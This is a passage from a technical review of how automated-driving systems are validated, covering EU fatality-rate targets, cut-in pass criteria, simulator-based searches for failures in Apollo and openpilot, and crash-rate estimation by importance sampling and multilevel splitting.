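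without a single death. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would take almost three and a half years. One death would raise the total to about 47 million hours. At the 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed, 30 million hours is 750 million miles, compared with their 275 million. The EU figure is the stricter of the two because, at that speed, it amounts to 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, while the American rate they used was 1.09.

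An hourly rate is also stricter per kilometre for faster vehicles. If the limit is one death in 10 million hours, a lorry that averages 80 km/h has to be more than five times as safe per kilometre as a town shuttle that averages 15 km/h, because it covers more than five times the distance in the same time.

The figure isn't binding. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, a guide from the Commission's research service, stress that it is "merely one example" and that a manufacturer may count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead, or use injuries or collisions. They recommend comparing a system with the most similar human-driven service: a shuttle with buses, a robotaxi with taxis, a hub-to-hub vehicle with lorries. They also warn that accident statistics don't clearly separate competent and careful drivers from the rest, so a system that only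 matches the average driver may be worse than a careful one. A manufacturer could allow for this by setting a stricter target.

This flexibility suits very different kinds of vehicle, but the manufacturer both chooses the benchmark and measures the vehicle against it, so the approval authority has to judge whether the choice was fair. If detailed data on comparable services do not exist, the guide allows expert judgement instead.

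An earlier draft (European Commission, 2021) proposed a different target of at most 10⁻⁹ hazardous errors per hour. Showing this by driving would take 3 billion error-free hours. CITA, an association of vehicle inspection bodies, objected in a comment within the draft that this target contradicted another clause, which compared the system with a careful human driver. The final text kept the comparison with human driving and made the numerical target an example.

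Nobody can drive 30 million hours before approval, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources. Ciuffo and colleagues accept simulation and also arguments that split the failure into parts. Suppose a fatal crash can happen only if the camera and the radar both miss the same obstacle. If each misses it once in 3,000 encounters, and the misses are independent, both miss it about once in 9 million. Testers can check each sensor's rate with about 9,000 encounters without a miss. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because heavy rain can affect both sensors at once.

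### Can a bad driver pass?

The main objection to pass limits is that a system can meet them and still drive badly in ordinary traffic. In the mild cut-in described earlier, with speeds of 50 and 40 km/h and a gap of 15 metres, a system could do nothing for 4.9 seconds, until the gap had shrunk to 1.3 metres, and then brake at 6 metres per second squared. By the EU's calculation, it would just avoid the crash, but its passengers would be frightened and the driver behind might well run into it.

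The limit is only one of many requirements in the EU rules. The European Commission also requires systems to keep "appropriate distances", avoid disrupting traffic and anticipate other vehicles that might cut in, so that they seldom need to brake hard. An authority could legally refuse to approve the late-braking system for failing these requirements, but they contain no numbers, so one assessor might object to a gap of 5 metres and another might accept it.

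A second reply is to build anticipation into the limit, as the fuzzy model does. Because the modelled driver slows down early, more crashes count as preventable, and the system has to avoid them too. This raises the standard, especially when a car drifts for a while and then swerves. But testers still record only whether there was a crash, and a machine can often make up for poor anticipation with fast reflexes. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, the fuzzy model's driver needs a TTC of about 1.4 seconds when he recognises the danger. The machine in the EU formula needs only 0.71 seconds, so it can respond about 0.7 seconds later and do just as well.

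Olleja and colleagues would also compare the timing of braking, and say that a system should generally brake neither later nor earlier than a competent human. This comparison would catch the late-braking system, but it would also penalise a system that brakes early and gently because its sensors have detected something a human could not. Myers and Saigol consider such braking undesirable because it can confuse other drivers, but they would occasionally accept it for benefits such as smoother traffic.

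The most convincing reply is to score safety margins and considerate driving directly, as Myers and Saigol propose. Small lapses are common enough to measure. If a regulator allowed the gap to fall below some minimum in one in 1,000 cut-ins, about 3,000 runs without such a lapse would show that a system met the standard, whereas a limit on deaths would require tens of millions. Each limit in their scoring covers outcomes of a given severity or worse, so a system can't improve its score for close following by crashing instead.

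A further suggestion, by analogy with workplace accidents, is that minor lapses can stand in for serious crashes that are too rare to count. This is much less certain for software, because a system could keep a perfect distance from other vehicles for years and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry.

Their proposal also leaves the hardest question to regulators: what the minimum gap should be, or how much a car should slow down when the driver ahead is behaving erratically. Testers can start without the answer because the prototype saves the speeds and distances from every run, so they can apply a new rule to old results without rerunning the scenarios.

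## Searching for failures in high-fidelity simulation

Testers can grade a run with a pass criterion, but they also need a way to choose which runs to try. The cut-in from the first section has 20 million variants, and the system under test may fail in only a few of them. Search programs use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, so they spend most of their time on scenarios in which the system comes close to failing.

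Most of this research uses high-fidelity simulators. These model the vehicle's motion and generate the camera images and other signals its sensors would produce, so the complete driving software can run in them. Zhong and colleagues published a survey of such searches for failures in December 2021, and later work has addressed some of the gaps they identified.

### The 2021 survey

The survey covers studies that tested whole systems with scenarios in high-fidelity simulators. It leaves out tests of single components, mathematical proofs of safety, deliberate attacks on the vehicle, and simpler simulators that produce no raw sensor data. Zhong and colleagues searched the main conferences and journals of the previous four years, followed citations in both directions, and found 32 papers. They included driver assistance as well as automated driving because researchers test both in similar ways.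 Several of the results therefore concern emergency braking and cruise control rather than self-driving cars.

The studies share a loop with three steps. One of the survey's examples is openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, following another car on a motorway in the open-source simulator CARLA:

1. *Generation.* The testers fix some things, such as the map, and leave others open, such as the speed of the car in front. The program picks values for the open parameters.
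2. *Execution.* At each time step, the simulator sends sensor data to the driving software, which returns commands for steering and braking. The simulator then moves all the vehicles.
3. *Evaluation.* The program scores the run, for example by the smallest distance between the two cars, and uses the score to choose new values.

In 24 of the 32 studies, the program adjusts its choice of scenarios only after a batch of runs finishes. Five studies use scenarios chosen entirely in advance. In the other three, the program steers the surrounding traffic during the run.

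### Which failures are worth finding

Of the 32 studies, 28 look for failures and four estimate a quantity such as the collision rate. The searches have three kinds of goal. Some try to find as many failures as possible in a fixed time, which suits a developer who wants a list of things to repair. Others look for the worst failure, such as the crash with the highest impact speed. The rest try to reach the first failure in as few runs as possible, which is useful for a quick check of new software.

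Researchers also restrict what counts as a useful failure. The table lists the main properties from the survey, each with an invented example of a cut-in it would rule out.

| Property | Usual definition | A cut-in it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The distance or time to collision (TTC) falls below a threshold, or the vehicles collide | A car moves in 50 metres ahead and pulls away |
| Avoidable | A proper reaction by the ego vehicle would have prevented the danger | A much slower car moves in 2 metres ahead |
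| Responsible | The ego vehicle is at least partly to blame | A car swerves into the back of the stationary ego vehicle |
| Natural | The other vehicles don't hit each other or a wall, and they arrive on time | A car bounces off a barrier into the ego vehicle's lane |
| Diverse | The failures differ from one another | The same cut-in again, with the gap 10 centimetres longer |

Almost all the searches looked for critical scenarios, but only one study required them to be avoidable and only one required natural traffic. Without such restrictions, the easiest way to cause a crash is to drive other cars at the ego vehicle. In one of the reviewed studies, Ghodsi and colleagues did this on purpose by turning the nearest vehicles towards the ego vehicle and making them accelerate for three seconds. We may learn little about the driving software from such a crash.

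The usual checks for responsibility are also weak. Some studies require only that the ego vehicle hit something in front of it or within range of its sensors. Hitting a car that cuts in 2 metres ahead meets both conditions, even if no driver could have stopped in time. The EU's cut-in formula or the UN's model drivers would make a better filter.

Many programs calculate the gap between two cars by taking the distance between their centres and subtracting half the length of each car. This works when one car follows another, but not when they are side by side. If two cars are 4.5 metres long and their centres are 3.5 metres apart in neighbouring lanes, the calculation gives a gap of minus 1 metre. The program would record a collision even though there are 1.7 metres of free space between the cars. Zhong and colleagues consider the approximation good enough when vehicles seldom change lanes,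 a condition that tests of cut-ins don't meet.

### How the programs choose the next scenario

**Combinatorial sampling** chooses scenarios without feedback from the simulator. Suppose a cut-in has five parameters with four possible values each, which makes 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 runs can include every pair of values, such as heavy rain with a short gap, at least once. Those runs may miss a failure that needs three specific values together, such as heavy rain, a short gap and a dark car. Researchers often use this method to choose the starting scenarios for another search.

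**Evolutionary search** was the most common method, used in 11 of the 32 studies. It keeps a population of scenarios, combines the most dangerous ones and makes small random changes. The example generation below uses invented numbers. The ego vehicle drives at 60 km/h, and a lower score is better.

| Scenario | Gap at cut-in | Other car's speed | Duration of lane change | Score: smallest distance in the run |
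|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m | 50 km/h | 4 s | 22 m |
| B | 12 m | 50 km/h | 4 s | 7 m |
| C | 30 m | 30 km/h | 2 s | 8 m |
| D | 45 m | 55 km/h | 5 s | 38 m |

1. *Selection.* The program chooses B and C as parents because they have the lowest scores. B is dangerous because the gap is short, and C because the other car is much slower.
2. *Crossover.* The first child takes the gap from B and the other two values from C, which gives 12 metres, 30 km/h and 2 seconds. The second child gets what is left, which is 30 metres, 50 km/h and 4 seconds.
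3. *Mutation.* The program shortens the first child's gap to 10 metres and the second child's lane change to 3 seconds.
4. *Simulation.* The first child ends in a collision, so its score is 0. The second child scores 19 metres.
5. *Survival.* The program keeps the best four of the six scenarios, which are both children and their parents. A and D drop out.

The first child crashed because it combined a danger from each parent. Its TTC at the cut-in was 1.2 seconds, above the EU formula's limit of 0.94 seconds for this speed difference, so the system should have avoided the crash. If the mutation had cut the gap to 7 metres, the TTC would have been 0.84 seconds and the crash would not have counted as a failure. The score does not distinguish between these two crashes, so a search without a filter would go on to gaps of 5 and 3 metres.

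**Simulated annealing** changes one scenario at a time. It always keeps a change that makes the scenario more dangerous, and sometimes keeps one that makes it safer, so that the search doesn't get stuck at a local optimum. If a change makes the score worse by an amount Δ, the program keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/t), where t is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For example, if a change raises the smallest TTC from 2 to 2.5 seconds, the program keeps it 61% of the time at a temperature of 1, and less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 0.1.

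**Bayesian optimisation** builds a statistical model that predicts the scores of scenarios nobody has run yet and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then runs the scenario with the greatest expected improvement on the best score so far. For example, suppose the closest approach so far is 2.5 metres. The model predicts 3 metres for one scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and 5 metres for another, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The expected improvement is about 4 centimetres for the first and 10 centimetres for the second, so the program runs the second even though its predicted distance is larger.

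This method learns a lot from each run, which helps when simulations are slow. The standard version works poorly with many parameters, whereas researchers have used evolutionary search with several hundred. One reviewed study, by Gangopadhyay and colleagues, looked for crashes with a pedestrian whom the ego vehicle could not see at first. Each time the program found a dangerous region, it excluded that region and restarted elsewhere to avoid repeatedly finding the same failure.

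**Reinforcement learning** uses rewards to train the other vehicles. In a lane-change study by Chen and colleagues, the other cars gained 50 points if the ego vehicle crashed and lost 100 if it completed its lane change. They also lost points for breaking traffic rules. This method can find a manoeuvre that unfolds over several seconds, such as drawing level, slowing down and then closing the gap. The result depends heavily on the rewards, and Zhong and colleagues found no systematic comparison of reward designs.

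They also could not say which of these methods is best overall. One study had found evolutionary search better than simulated annealing, but only for one emergency braking system. There was no common benchmark, and each group tended to test its own method on a system it had chosen itself.

### Three searches and what they found

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, tested an industrial emergency braking system for pedestrians in the commercial simulator PreScan. They varied the weather, fog, visibility and road shape, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. The road and weather settings alone had 11,242 combinations. At an average of 1.2 minutes per simulation, running each combination once would have taken more than nine days.

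One study combined evolutionary search with a decision tree, which splits the finished runs into groups by one condition at a time. In an early tree, 21% of the 1,200 runs were critical. The share was 41% on curves with a radius of 10 to 40 metres and 2% on other roads. It rose to 69% among runs on those curves in which the pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or more and within a certain range of directions. The program then concentrated its search on the groups with a high share of critical runs, built a new tree and repeated the process.

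Over 15 runs of 24 hours each, the method found 731 distinct critical scenarios (about 49 per run), and an ordinary evolutionary search found 411 (about 27 per run). The repetitions make this comparison more convincing than most, though it covers only one system.

The trees may have been more useful to engineers than the count. In early results, curves did not show up as dangerous, which surprised the researchers. They traced the result to an error in the sensor's time-to-collision output, which had caused them to label some real collisions as harmless. Three engineers who saw the final results suggested using a camera with a wider view or adding a second camera, because pedestrians on a curve enter the camera's view late.

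However, the definition of "critical" was narrow. A scenario qualified only if the system recognised the pedestrian with more than 50% certainty and then hit them at more than 30 km/h. This excluded slower crashes and crashes in which the camera never recognised the pedestrian. The second omission is serious because failing to detect a person is among the worst errors such a system can make.

*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested a far more complete system, version 3.5 of Apollo, the open-source Level 4 driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Fuzzing means feeding a program many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. *AV-FUZZER* altered the manoeuvres of other cars, such as changing lanes or changing their target speed, on one motorway and one city road in the simulator LGSVL.

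AV-Fuzzer scores a moment as the distance the ego vehicle can travel before hitting something, minus the distance it needs to stop. When the evolutionary search finds a near miss, a second search explores small variations of it. If the scores stop improving, the program generates 1,000 random candidates and restarts with those least similar to the ones already tried.

Each method had 10 hours on each road. A simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so this allowed only about 330 runs in all.

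| Method | Motorway, 10 hours | City road, 10 hours | Types of failure after 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Random manoeuvres | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals of 13 and 5 are small, and Li and colleagues don't report repeating the searches. If AV-Fuzzer and reinforcement learning were equally good and each failure independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The last column is stronger evidence, since the other methods did not reach five types even with ten times as many hours.

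In one type of failure, Apollo detected two cars driving side by side as a single car in the next lane and accelerated towards the one in its own lane. In another, a slow car drifted into Apollo's path and Apollo failed to predict where the car was going. In one such run, Apollo estimated the car's speed as zero when it was moving at 4.56 metres per second.

A third type is more debatable. Apollo was following a car that hit a stationary vehicle and stopped abruptly. Apollo began to brake from 41 km/h with 7.3 metres left, but needed at least 8.75 metres to stop. Li and colleagues classify all their crashes as avoidable and Apollo's fault, and a longer following distance would have prevented this one. But a collision stops a car much faster than braking does, so a rule about cars that brake as hard as they can does not clearly cover this case. The scenario would also fail the survey's test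 for natural traffic, although pile-ups like this happen on real roads.

AutoFuzz, the third program, comes from Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, two of whom also worked on the survey. They describe it in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). AutoFuzz generates more candidates than it can simulate and discards those too similar to known failures. A neural network, trained on the finished runs, then picks the candidates most likely to fail, and the program adjusts them slightly to make failure even more likely. This step takes little time because it requires no simulation.

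In the CARLA and SVL (formerly LGSVL) simulators, AutoFuzz found 10–39% more distinct violations than the best competing method. Violations include collisions, driving into the wrong lane, and driving off the road. A collision counts only if the ego vehicle was moving and the object it hit was within range of its sensors.

### Roadworks and other temporary changes

None of the 32 studies varied temporary changes to the road, the third of the five layers in the scenario model, and only one varied traffic signs. Zhong and colleagues thought both were likely to cause failures. For example, laser sensor readings at a motorway construction site can differ from the vehicle's stored map, so that the vehicle misjudges its position.

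Later work has begun to include roadworks. *Text2Scenario* (2025), which turns written descriptions into simulated scenarios, lists a construction zone with shifted and narrowed lanes and workers near the road, and another scenario with cones, barricades and people directing traffic. A description is only a functional scenario, though. To search for failures, testers also need ranges for parameters such as the length over which the cones close a lane, the spacing between cones and the remaining width.

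*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) groups records of incidents on real roads by road type, what each vehicle was doing and whether there was a work zone, then generates a short narrative for each group. In one, cones gradually narrow a motorway. The automated vehicle slows to keep its distance, but a car in the next lane follows the line of cones and scrapes its left side.

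Incidents involving automated vehicles are a better source for this purpose than ordinary police reports. Researchers had used police reports in 2019 to reconstruct crashes in simulation, but Zhong and colleagues objected that situations that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for software. The narrative about the cones doesn't establish that the automated vehicle could have avoided the contact, so it needs the same check as any other crash. Incident records also can't include failures that haven't happened yet.

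### Testing systems that companies would use

Many of the methods in the survey had worked on only one or two fairly simple systems. Five of the 32 studies tested Apollo and two tested openpilot. Others used proprietary driver assistance, research prototypes, or controllers that received the exact position of every object from the simulator. A controller given exact positions can't mistake two cars for one, so a search can't find that failure.

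Tests on Apollo show that these methods can find real defects in complex software. *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021) reports several flaws that random tests and human testers would rarely have found, all of which had been confirmed and fixed in a 6.x version of Apollo. These fixes are better evidence than simulated crashes alone because they show that the software needed correcting.

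Apollo is still a common choice. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used Apollo and FrenetiX, an academic motion planner, to study encounters between several automated vehicles. The experiments covered two simulators and six road networks modelled on real roads, with ten repetitions. They were broader than AV-Fuzzer's experiments on two roads, but they do not show how well the method would work on a robotaxi company's software.

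*Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) applied a search built for emergency braking to automated valet parking, with a pedestrian who appears from behind a pillar or a parked car. A surrogate is a model that predicts the simulator's result using little computation, so that the search can skip runs that look harmless. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a scenario is harmless, the search may miss a real failure.

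In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a leading car company, who named 12 challenges in testing. They gave priority to two, both about end-to-end systems: how to test them, and how to know when the testing is complete. Song and colleagues then analysed 17 studies relevant to these challenges, most of which were about generating critical scenarios. Another scenario generator helps with the first challenge but does little for the second, because finding more failures doesn't show how many remain. Song and colleagues conclude that a gap between research and industrial practice persists.

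### How many failures is that?

The 2021 survey found at least seven ways to count failures. Some researchers counted every failed run. Others counted only failed runs with different parameters, or with parameters at least a minimum distance apart. Others judged by eye which failures were distinct.

Suppose five cut-ins end in a crash, at gaps of 8, 9, 10, 15 and 16 metres, and are otherwise identical. Counting every crash gives five failures. If gaps must differ by at least 2 metres to count as distinct, there are three (8, 10 and 15). With a threshold of 5 metres, there are two. If the same error made the software recognise the other car too late in all five runs, a programmer would count one bug. AutoFuzz counts violations as distinct only if their parameters are at least a minimum distance apart, so its totals depend on the distance the researchers choose.

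*DriveFuzz* (2022) counts bugs instead of scenarios. It reports 30 new bugs in two driving systems, Autoware and the CARLA Behavior Agent, and three more in the CARLA simulator, so a simulated crash may be the result of a fault in the simulator.

| Study | Failures found | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Abdessalem and colleagues | 731 | A critical scenario that differs in a road or weather setting, or clearly in a speed, position or direction |
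| Li and colleagues | 59 in 200 hours | A scenario that ends in a crash that is Apollo's fault |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | A type of failure with a similar cause, in the researchers' judgement |
| *DriveFuzz* | 30 | A bug in a driving system |

These numbers are not comparable, and the largest isn't necessarily the most valuable. AV-Fuzzer found all five of its types within the first 20 hours, and the next 180 hours produced 46 more crashes but no new type. The later crashes might still help a developer confirm a repair. The search may have found every type of failure possible on those two roads, or it may have been unable to reach the others.

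Counting failures by cause seems most useful for repairs, but it is slow, requires access to the software and is especially hard for end-to-end systems. Counting them by distance between parameters is automatic and repeatable, so it is better for comparing search programs, as long as everyone uses the same parameters and threshold.

### When the same test gives different results

The same scenario can pass in one run and fail in the next. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) cites experiments by Amini and colleagues in which repeating a driving test changed the verdict, and this variation also affected the search programs. The result can change, for example, because messages between parts of the software arrive in a different order or a neural network takes slightly longer to process an image.

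If a scenario fails in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the failure. Ten runs reduce that chance to about 3%, but at AV-Fuzzer's 3.6 minutes per simulation they take 36 minutes, so a search could examine only a tenth as many scenarios in the same time. Repeating only the scenarios that produce near misses is a reasonable compromise.

Unstable tests also complicate debugging. In delta debugging, a program removes parts of a failing test, such as one of the other cars, and checks whether the failure still occurs. If it does, the removed part was unnecessary. But an unstable test may pass by chance, and the program could then wrongly conclude that the removed car had caused the crash. The 2026 method therefore treats the failure as probabilistic and tries to limit how many repetitions it needs.

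Testers can also check a failure by rerunning it in another simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares a search that uses several simulators with a search that uses only one. It measures the valid-failure rate, which is the share of selected failures that occur again in a simulator the search did not use. This check helps filter out crashes caused by a quirk of one simulator, but two simulators can share an error, and agreement between them does not replace a test on a real vehicle.

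*SimFusion* (2026) aims to reduce computing time through multi-fidelity simulation, which combines fast, rough simulations with slow, detailed ones. The time saved depends on how well the rough simulations predict the results of the detailed ones. A rough simulator without camera images could identify a dangerous gap between vehicles, but it could not show that the camera software fails to recognise a car.

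### Scenarios from language models and diffusion models

The evolutionary searches in the survey vary the numerical parameters of a scenario designed by an engineer. Generative AI can produce the scenario itself. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) divides the generators into several families, including language models, diffusion models and older generative networks.

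A tester might ask a language model for "a van that blocks the view of a child at a crossing, in light rain". The model writes the scenario in a structured form or as code, often in a specialised language such as Scenic, and the simulator runs it. The tester can then use ordinary language to ask for changes, such as moving the van closer. In OmniTester, a second language model checks whether the generated scenario matches the request.

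This makes it much quicker to build unusual scenarios. *Text2Scenario* includes animals, school zones, toll booths and emergency vehicles in its list, and a search limited to gaps and speeds would never reach most of these. But a scenario that matches the request may be harmless or physically impossible, and the second model's check doesn't show that the driving system has failed, so testers still have to run the scenario and apply a pass criterion.

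Diffusion models are better suited to generating movement. During training, the model learns to remove random noise that has been added to recorded traffic. To generate a scenario, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step until plausible vehicle paths remain. The 2025 survey lists at least nine generators of this kind. Four steer the process towards a goal, such as a near collision, and five make the paths fit a given context, such as the road layout.

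The main difficulty is making traffic dangerous but still realistic. If the model is steered weakly, it mostly produces the ordinary traffic it learned from. If it is steered strongly, the other cars may start to attack the ego vehicle, as in some of the earlier searches. *AnchorDrive* (2026) combines the two kinds of model. A language model first plays out a dangerous scenario, and a diffusion model then regenerates it, guided by anchor points. The language model can produce scenarios that are rare in recorded traffic, and the diffusion model can make the movements more realistic.

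*Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a second survey of these generators, covers scenario analysis as well as generation. Generators are hard to compare for the same reasons as search programs. A generator that produces 100 crashes may have found 100 weaknesses, or one weakness 100 times, or a way to make other cars drive so badly that no driver could avoid a crash.

### Why a count of failures is not a crash rate

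The share of runs that fail depends on the search method as much as on the vehicle. In 20 hours of tests on the same version of Apollo and the same two roads, about 0.3% of runs failed with random manoeuvres and about 4% with AV-Fuzzer. Neither figure is Apollo's true crash rate, because AV-Fuzzer searches for failures and real drivers do not choose speeds and lane changes at random.

The share of critical runs can also change during a single search. In the 2018 study, it was 21% in the early decision tree and 42% in a later tree with 3,367 runs. The braking system had not changed, but the program had learned to choose scenarios that were more likely to be critical.

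A crash rate also depends on how often each situation occurs on the road. Suppose a braking system fails in half of all encounters with a running pedestrian on a tight curve. If a car has such an encounter once in 100,000 hours, the system fails this way once in 200,000 hours. If the encounter happens once in 1,000 hours, the failures are 100 times as frequent. A search can produce the same list of crashes in both cases. Statistical methods such as importance sampling can correct for the search's focus on dangerous situations, but only if testers know how often each situation occurs.

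For the same reason, a count of failures is a poor way to compare two vehicles. Zhong and colleagues point out that a search program may be better at finding failures in one system than in another. A program that varies only the movements of cars could find 50 failures in a vehicle with a weak planner and none in a vehicle that can't recognise pedestrians at night. A result of zero failures is no more reliable. In its 10 hours on the motorway, the random search found no failures in Apollo, while AV-Fuzzer found five.

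## Estimating crash rates and coverage from scenarios

To turn scenario results into a crash rate, testers need two figures for each scenario: how often a vehicle meets it, known as its exposure, and how likely the system is to crash when it does. They multiply the two and add up the results:

**crash rate = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × probability of a crash)**

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) also multiplies each term by the harm the crash would cause, which gives a risk of injury instead of a count of crashes. Op den Camp and de Gelder, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, argue that authorities need a measure they can explain to politicians and the public.

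The robotaxi in this invented example meets only three kinds of danger.

| Scenario | Times per hour | Probability of a crash | Crashes per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| The car ahead brakes hard | 0.1 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle | 0.01 | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| **Total** | | | **80** |

The rarest scenario contributes more than half of the total. If the testers had forgotten it, they would have estimated 30 crashes per million hours. If human drivers on the same streets have 60, the robotaxi crashes a third more often than they do, but the incomplete sum makes it seem to crash half as often. More simulations of the other two scenarios would only make the testers more confident in the wrong figure.

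Omitting a scenario always lowers the total, because no scenario can have a negative crash rate. Errors in exposure can raise or lower it. Testers usually take exposure from human driving, but *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that automated vehicles may behave differently. If the robotaxi leaves longer gaps than people do, other drivers may cut in twice as often, which would raise the total from 80 to 90. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes the same objection to an earlier study by de Gelder and colleagues, who measured exposure by having experienced drivers follow a set route.

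Reversing the same calculation gives the acceptable failure rates that Myers and Saigol use. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for one level of injury means that the system may behave dangerously in at most one in 2 million encounters with a partly blocked lane. Measuring such a small probability is difficult.

### Why random sampling is too slow

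The obvious method is to draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur, and count the crashes. The precision of the estimated crash rate depends on the number of crashes, not the number of runs. A count of 100 crashes typically varies by about 10, or 10%. If the system crashes once in a million runs, the testers need about 100 million runs to see 100 crashes.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, give the general formula. For a crash probability p and a relative error ε, the number of runs is about

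**N = (1 − p) / (p × ε²)**

At ten seconds per run, 100 million runs would take one simulator almost 32 years in real time. A company with 1,000 simulators could finish in 12 days, but a system ten times as safe would need ten times as many runs.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic. To correct for this, they weight each run by the scenario's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test.

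For example, suppose one in 1,000 cut-ins leaves a gap of less than 5 metres, and the testers use such gaps in half of their 10,000 runs. A short-gap run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and an ordinary run has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If 50 of the short-gap runs end in a crash and none of the others do, the estimated crash probability is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. The raw share of crashes, 0.5%, is 500 times as high. With plain sampling, 10,000 runs would probably have produced no crashes.

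If just one of the ordinary runs ends in a crash, the estimate rises to 21 times its previous value, because that crash has a weight of about 2. The estimate is therefore unstable when the system fails in situations that the testers considered safe and seldom tried. If they left those situations out, the estimate would not include the failures at all. Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if every scenario that can end in a crash has some chance of being chosen.

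### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. A crash usually follows a near miss, which follows a slightly less serious one. The table shows an invented example for cut-ins, using the smallest time to collision (TTC) in each run.

| Stage | Smallest TTC in the run | Share of the previous stage | Probability so far |
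|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 4 s | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | Below 2.5 s | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | Below 1.5 s | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | Below 0.8 s | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | Below 0.3 s | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | Collision | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |

The program works as follows:

1. It simulates 1,000 random cut-ins and finds the TTC that a tenth of them fall below, here 4 seconds.
2. It discards the other 900.
3. It copies the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again, and varies the copies slightly. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the scenarios as realistic as before and the TTC below 4 seconds.
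4. It finds the TTC that a tenth of the new set fall below, and repeats the process until it reaches collisions.

Multiplying the six shares gives 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the 1,000 runs in each stage were independent, the estimate would have a typical error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision, instead of the roughly 6,000 used here. In practice the difference is smaller, because the copies resemble one another and each may need several changes.

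The program can also miss a failure that has no near misses around it. Suppose the software fails to recognise a lorry with a mirrored side, even when the lorry cuts in 40 metres ahead. Cut-ins at that distance are otherwise harmless, so unless the first 1,000 runs include the mirrored lorry, the program will discard that region and never test it again.

### Tests on openpilot

Norden and colleagues used both methods on openpilot, the open-source driver assistance system. They placed it among five other vehicles on about a kilometre of simulated motorway and varied the weather, the starting positions and the behaviour of the other drivers. Each run lasted up to ten seconds. A run counted as a failure if the TTC fell below 0.1 seconds, so the failures include some near misses.

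openpilot failed in about one run in 10,000. At 20 metres per second, this is one failure in 1,250 miles. For the rarest events, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to ten times compared with the same number of plain runs. The researchers then trained a model on the failures and used it for importance sampling, which reduced the variance by about 100 times. For common events, such as a TTC below 1.5 seconds, plain sampling was more efficient than splitting.

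To check the results, the researchers ran about 160,000 plain simulations. These produced only about 16 failures, so the benchmark is uncertain by roughly a quarter. The figure of 1,250 miles also applies to a modified version of openpilot. The simulator had no radar, which most cars with openpilot used, and it omitted the feature that switches the system off when the driver looks away.

The individual failures were more informative than the rate. In one, low sun blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly gave the position of the car ahead with high uncertainty. The planning software made poor use of this uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Neither part had failed badly, so testing them separately would probably have missed the problem.

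### Training traffic to be dangerous

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues published *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* in *Nature*. Earlier methods worked mainly for short scenarios with a few vehicles, but the group wanted to estimate crash rates over whole drives, in which hundreds of decisions by other drivers might matter.

In the simulation, the other vehicles normally behave like those in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the program picks the vehicle that poses the greatest danger and makes it more likely to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network sets the probability. At each step, the program divides the move's probability in ordinary traffic by its probability in the simulation, then multiplies these ratios to get a weight for the whole drive.

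Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing that happens in traffic leads to a crash. The group therefore deleted the uneventful moments and trained only on the critical ones, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. The program lost points for crashes with large weights, because those make the estimate unstable. It did not get points for every crash, since that teaches a program to attack the vehicle, as in some of the searches for failures.

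| Test | Runs needed with plain sampling | Runs needed with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These are the numbers of runs needed for an estimate within about 30% at 90% confidence. On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual vehicles. Nobody could drive 20 million runs on a track, so the last two speed-ups are based on a calculation.

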